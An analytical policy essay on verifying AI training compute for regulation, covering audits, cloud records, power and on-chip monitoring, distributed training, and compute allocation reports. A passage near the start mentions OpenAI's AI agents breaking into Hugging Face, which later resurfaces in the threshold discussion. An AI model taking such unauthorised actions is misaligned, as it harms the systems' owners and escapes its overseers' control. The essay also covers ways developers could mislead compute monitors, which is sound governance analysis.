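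An audit with an error of 6% could be accurate enough to enforce a limit on research but not to rule out a hidden training run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little under 0.5% of a year's compute at a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, about a dozen such runs would fit within the error. The audit would be more informative at a smaller developer, because a company needs at least 134,000 H100s for 6% of its yearly compute to cover one run of that size.

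Someone also has to pay the auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens METR used to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Gujarat experiment suggests that paying auditors from a central fund would be safer. California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, and Ziosi and colleagues say the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

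### Confirmation from a cloud provider

Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already collect detailed usage data to bill customers and monitor performance. Erben and colleagues explain how a regulator could use this data to check a reported total. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long time, it probably carried out a large training run. The number of chips and the hours they were rented give an upper limit on the run's size.

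A customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days could have performed 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it reported a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to explain what the chips did for more than three quarters of that time. They might have been used for experiments or serving users, so the provider's data would reveal the discrepancy but might not show whether the reported figure was accurate.

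This evidence is most convincing when the provider has no stake in the developer's success. Google trains its models on its own chips, so it would be confirming its own figures. The EU also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for data to prove that they have complied, which an honest developer could do today.

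A dishonest developer could divide its work among several cloud providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied how developers might split or modify workloads to avoid regulation and concluded that cloud providers could probably detect such attempts. A regulator that received data from every provider could also add the parts together.

To find undeclared runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips for one. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The revoked US executive order had called for a limited version of this for foreign customers. Regulators could also map large clusters using company announcements and chip sellers' records. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive methods, such as satellite surveillance,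 mainly for companies suspected of persistent fraud. Because all these methods show only who could have trained a large model, regulators would still have to find out whether any of them had done so.

### Employees

Whistleblowers need no special access, and they can expose false totals and undeclared runs. They are especially important at companies that own their data centres, where no cloud provider can supply independent records. But a regulator can't schedule whistleblowing the way it schedules inspections, so silence from employees is weak evidence that a company has declared everything.

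### Power measurement

Arithmetic uses energy, so a chip's power consumption indicates roughly how much work it does without revealing the model or its training data. In 2026, a researcher tested this on a computer with two Nvidia V100 chips by training small language models in 88 configurations. A counter in the training software supplied the true number of operations. The researcher calibrated several estimators on two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 200 random splits.

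One estimator used only power readings:

C ≈ (E − w · t) / e

Here C is the number of operations, E the energy the chips used above their idle level, w a fixed overhead in watts, t the length of the run, and e the energy per operation. The median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips increased the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4%. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimators, the median error rose to about 25% for the most effective approach, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

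Even these errors are smaller than the errors in estimates from benchmark scores, which are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But an estimate 41% too low would put a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP below the European threshold.

The experiment does not show how well the method would work in a large data centre. Each V100 held a complete copy of a small model, whereas a large run splits its model across many chips, which spend much more time exchanging data. All the test runs also used the same number format. DeepSeek-V3's training mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which use different amounts of energy per operation but count equally under the Commission's rules. Power readings also include the energy used for recomputation, which those rules exclude.

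The test was also easier than real monitoring because the same person designed both the estimators and the misleading workloads. A company with a large budget and a strong motive might find better ways to mislead the estimators. The researcher also assumed that nobody would tamper with the power readings, which came from the chips' own sensors.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to measure the current supplied to a chip. The system learns the normal pattern of current during idle time and inference, then raises an alarm when the current looks different. It does not count FLOP, but it could detect training on chips that a company had declared it was using only to serve customers. In tests, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8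 hours of declared work.

At that rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would cause more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings, perhaps by looking for alarms on many chips at once. They would also have to supervise the recording of normal work that the system learns from, because a corrupt recording can make the system miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

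### Counters and snapshots on the chip

Today's AI chips keep counts of their own activity, but these counts are poor evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. A developer normally has that control over its own machines.

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, proposes adding a separate processor to monitor each AI chip. The processor would sit in an enclosure that would show signs of any tampering. Together, the monitoring processors in a cluster could verify a run's FLOP count without the developer having to reveal its model or data. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think the extra hardware should add no more than 1 or 2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% where regulations require it.

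A developer could add monitoring software to existing computers fairly quickly, but it would depend on those computers' limited security. Firmware, the low-level code that controls a device, is harder to alter but usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation. Separate monitoring hardware could fit existing chips, though an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Building the monitor into new chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI development. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

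Even a perfect counter would not produce the figure a law requires, because it could not distinguish operations that contributed to a released model from those that belonged to an abandoned experiment. Someone would still have to apply the counting rules.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines evidence from chips with retained records. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Shavit adapts Proof-of-Learning, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model and a checker repeats short stretches of training to see whether one version leads to the next. At Heim and Koessler's prices, repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700,000.

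Snapshots could also expose undeclared runs, because inspectors would find weights that no declared run had produced. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s, roughly 2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If inspectors checked 160 of the company's chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. This works only if they know about every chip, so Shavit would also track chips through the supply chain.

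In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for Shavit's system did not yet exist. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in a 2026 forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that technical verification tools are still not ready to deploy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that all parties had verified, where they could run confidential checks. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that is designed for existing hardware and that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts.

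Tools for checking FLOP totals may not be the first verification tools developed. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in tools that confirm chips are only performing inference. These could support a complete pause on training. A compute threshold requires a harder measurement, because training is still legal under it and the regulator needs to know how much took place.

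### Training runs spread over many sites

Large data centres are hard to hide, so a developer might spread a run over many small sites. Training normally requires very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately and exchange much less data. Researchers at MIRI have proposed a treaty that would require registration of any site with more computing power than 16 H100s. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, simulated how much hardware a developer would need if no site exceeded that limit. The hardware would cost $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

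The smaller run is the more realistic threat because it would need 34 sites, while the larger one would need about 4,700 sites and 75,000 chips. Spreading a run so widely also wastes compute. Rahman estimates that the larger run would produce a model no better than one from an efficient conventional run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The simulation also allows about two years for each run because it assumes a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that runs longer than about four and a half months make little sense at current rates of progress. The 34 sites would complete less than a fifth of their run in that time, so a developer who wanted to finish within it would need far more hardware.

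These results extrapolate a long way from experiments. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the smaller simulated run. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the thresholds but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

For now, a developer has little need to scatter its chips, because neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws require companies to register clusters. Rahman expects that if governments introduced a register, monitoring internet traffic would do little to find unregistered sites. Tracking individual chips would work better, especially combined with whistleblower programmes and inspections. A scattered run needs more chips than a concentrated one, so the developer would have to keep more chips out of the records.

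## Does an accurate figure tell a regulator what it needs to know?

If every developer counted its training compute correctly and an auditor confirmed each total, a regulator would know how much computation went into training each model. It would still not know what the model could do or how much additional compute the company had spent on research. Anthropic drew attention to this problem in December 2026, when it revealed that it trains most of its models with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

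### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. According to IT之家, he argued that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

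McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, used alone, could miss some very capable models. He blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, presumably because the OpenAI models involved had used less compute than that. Only OpenAI could confirm whether they had. He still regards compute as essential to AI research, but he wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

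He did not give a total for any model or name the models above 10^26. backslashN reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data or the training of teacher models. If Anthropic trained a large internal model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used it to teach a smaller model trained with 5 × 10^25, the smaller model would be below 10^26 under the European Commission's rules, although training both took 3.5 × 10^26.

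"Most" is also ambiguous, because a company can release several versions of a model that share the same pre-training. A company that released four such versions and one much larger model could say that 80% of its models were below the threshold, even if the larger model had used most of the compute.

Outsiders had some reason to expect higher figures. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), the writer Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the standard formula. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov cut the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3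 × 10^25 FLOP. This revision assumes that the Opus 4 models are among those McCandlish meant.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate. When it supported California's SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended that large developers be subject to a threshold of 10^25, which is now in dispute in Congress. McCandlish's statement supports that recommendation. The statement also makes Anthropic look more efficient than its rivals, which is useful to the company because it has just filed to sell shares.

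On the other hand, McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage. A company deserves more trust when it argues for a rule that would bind it than when it argues for an exemption. Still, Anthropic benefits only if its totals look low, and nobody outside the company could check them.

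### How the statement changed the policy argument

A single frontier model below 10^26 operations is enough to make the case against a threshold at that level. If McCandlish is right that even one model falls below it, California's law misses a model that legislators would probably have wanted to cover. An exact total would add little to this argument.

His claim about algorithms needs much more evidence. Suppose a company's best model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP last year and its new one used 9 × 10^25. Both are below 10^26, yet compute has grown 4.5-fold, close to the industry's usual rate. Anthropic would have to publish compute totals for successive models before anyone could tell how much of its progress came from better methods.

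Readers quickly applied the statement to international agreements. One commenter, backslashN, called it really bad news for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. Another, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

Nesov was less pessimistic, because whether an agreement works depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are guesses too. If the compute figures are three times too high, a project could match the model without exceeding an agreed limit of 10^26 FLOP.

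### Why equal totals can hide unequal abilities

Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, for example by helping it learn more from each token. If this were the only change, regulators could keep up by revising the threshold from time to time. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a paper by Epoch AI and co-writers at Google DeepMind, argues that revisions will probably not be enough, because developers have also changed what they spend compute on.

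Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of how a model can improve greatly with little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from letting o1-high think for longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone.

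DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved even more during reinforcement learning, from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition. This stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so a regulator comparing the model's total compute before and after would have seen an increase of only about 20%.

When Epoch AI wrote the essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and pre-training compute four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training catches up within half a year, and after that it can grow only as fast as companies add chips. Totals that include post-training would then cover much more of the relevant work. They would still weight operations in pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, though researchers don't yet know how useful one is relative to the other.

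Distillation separates a model's ability from its own training compute even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Meta used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The Commission's rule for teacher models would leave Behemoth's training compute out of the smaller models' totals.

Developers can also spend compute on creating better training material. Generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments, with tools, tasks and rules for grading the results. A developer that reuses such environments for its next model benefits from them again with little extra compute.

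Finally, a model can become more useful after training ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a Claude model tools that it would otherwise lack. Longer thinking also helps. It uses little compute compared with training, and none of that compute counts towards the training total. No model could finish the simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 6 × 10^18 FLOP for that many tokens, which is less than a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

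### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this criticism when they argued that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter for selecting models to evaluate more closely. Epoch AI and its co-authors also think compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which only lead to some unnecessary testing by the developer and the regulator, but badly for dangerous models below it, because nothing triggers the tests that would reveal the danger. Epoch AI and its co-writers expected frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. McCandlish's statement makes that less certain but does not refute it, since Anthropic's strongest models may be above 10^26.

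A regulator also has to decide what a compute threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models should normally rise, because the compute used at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both aims for long. Much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from the different aims of companies that fear needless rules for ordinary models and researchers who fear that ordinary models will soon be dangerous.

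For a fixed level of danger, a low threshold with cheap initial tests seems the better choice. A developer just above the threshold could run a short set of standard tests, and only models that did well on them would need a full evaluation. This would still miss models trained with very little compute, so the regulator would also need the power to examine a model because of its abilities, as the Commission can.

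### Would another measure work better?

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies pace AI development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

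Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids one weakness of a FLOP total. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he uses OpenAI's models as examples. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

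*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports two other objections from Kaplan. Developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, so evasion would have almost no downside for them. They might also shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

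A compute total that includes post-training covers work that pretraining loss misses, and a developer can make the total look better only by leaving work out. Compute and loss are more informative together. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI had also published the compute for each model, readers could have seen whether larger runs or better methods caused the change. They would still have had to trust OpenAI, which measured the losses on text from its own codebase.

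Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but harder to reduce to a public number. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with a high level of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

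### Final training runs as a share of research

Even a complete total for every released model would leave out most of the compute that companies use for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
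| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for things such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took FLOP totals mainly from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars, assuming a range of prices and utilisation rates. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later.

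The shares for individual companies are uncertain. Denain and Wu's estimate for one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. If they leave out video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though this is too low because the spending total still includes research on video. Z.ai's figure covers rented computing but not the company's own hardware, so its true share could be lower than 12.3%.

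The percentages are also shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and reach 40% utilisation, while other research reaches 20%. The final runs would then account for about 18% of the operations, which is still a small minority.

Three companies are too few to establish a rule for the industry. They also provide only weak evidence for the plausible theory that companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit the theory, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

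The main finding still matters to regulators because a company can spend far more on research without releasing any model with a large training compute total. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. This spending includes the cost of serving customers, but Downing reports that research and development accounted for most of the compute bill in the first half of 2026.

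### Reporting how a company divides its compute

A regulator could instead ask how the company allocates all its compute. This report would cover experiments and unreleased models, and show whether the company was moving chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic published a trial version in September 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and said it could be important in any future effort to slow development.

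Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and described the figure as conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic did not count work that improved both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out some of the compute used for safety classifiers, which screen for harmful content. If the mixed work had taken another 10% of the compute, a company that counted it as safety research could have reported 16% for the same week.

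News reports disagree about another figure in the snapshot. IT之家 reports that safety work made up about 12% of Anthropic's AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of all AI R&D compute. A standard report would need definitions clear enough to prevent such confusion.

One week's compute figures can give a rough idea of a company's priorities at that moment, but they cannot show a trend. A large training run can also change safety's share of compute even if the safety work stays the same. If safety uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and the company starts a run that adds another 100, safety's share falls to 3%. Monthly reports, as California's SB 27 would require, would make such swings easier to recognise and stop a company from choosing a flattering week.

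The percentage of compute used for safety research is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team that studies a small model for a year may contribute more to safety than one that runs a compute-intensive test overnight. If a rule rewarded a high percentage, companies could raise theirs by running wasteful experiments or relabelling capability research as safety research, so the regulator would need an auditor who could examine individual projects.

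Even the company's total compute can be hard to define. Microsoft uses its own chips to serve OpenAI's models to customers, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether that counts as OpenAI's compute. If a company splits 100 units of compute equally between research and serving customers, research's share is 50%. Counting another 20 units that a partner uses to serve the same models would lower that share to 42%, even though the compute used for research is unchanged.

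A regulator can use company accounts to partly check how compute is split between research and serving customers. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research took about 60% of the total. If Anthropic reported a research share of 30% for that year, it would have to explain the difference. The regulator could not use the accounts to confirm the 6% for safety, because that figure depends on how Anthropic classified each project.

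Percentages also don't show growth in total compute. If a company quadruples its research compute and still uses 6% of it for safety, the percentage stays the same while the compute available for making models more capable quadruples. A regulator that wants to know how fast AI is developing therefore needs the number of chip-hours in each category as well as the percentages, over a long enough period to see the change.
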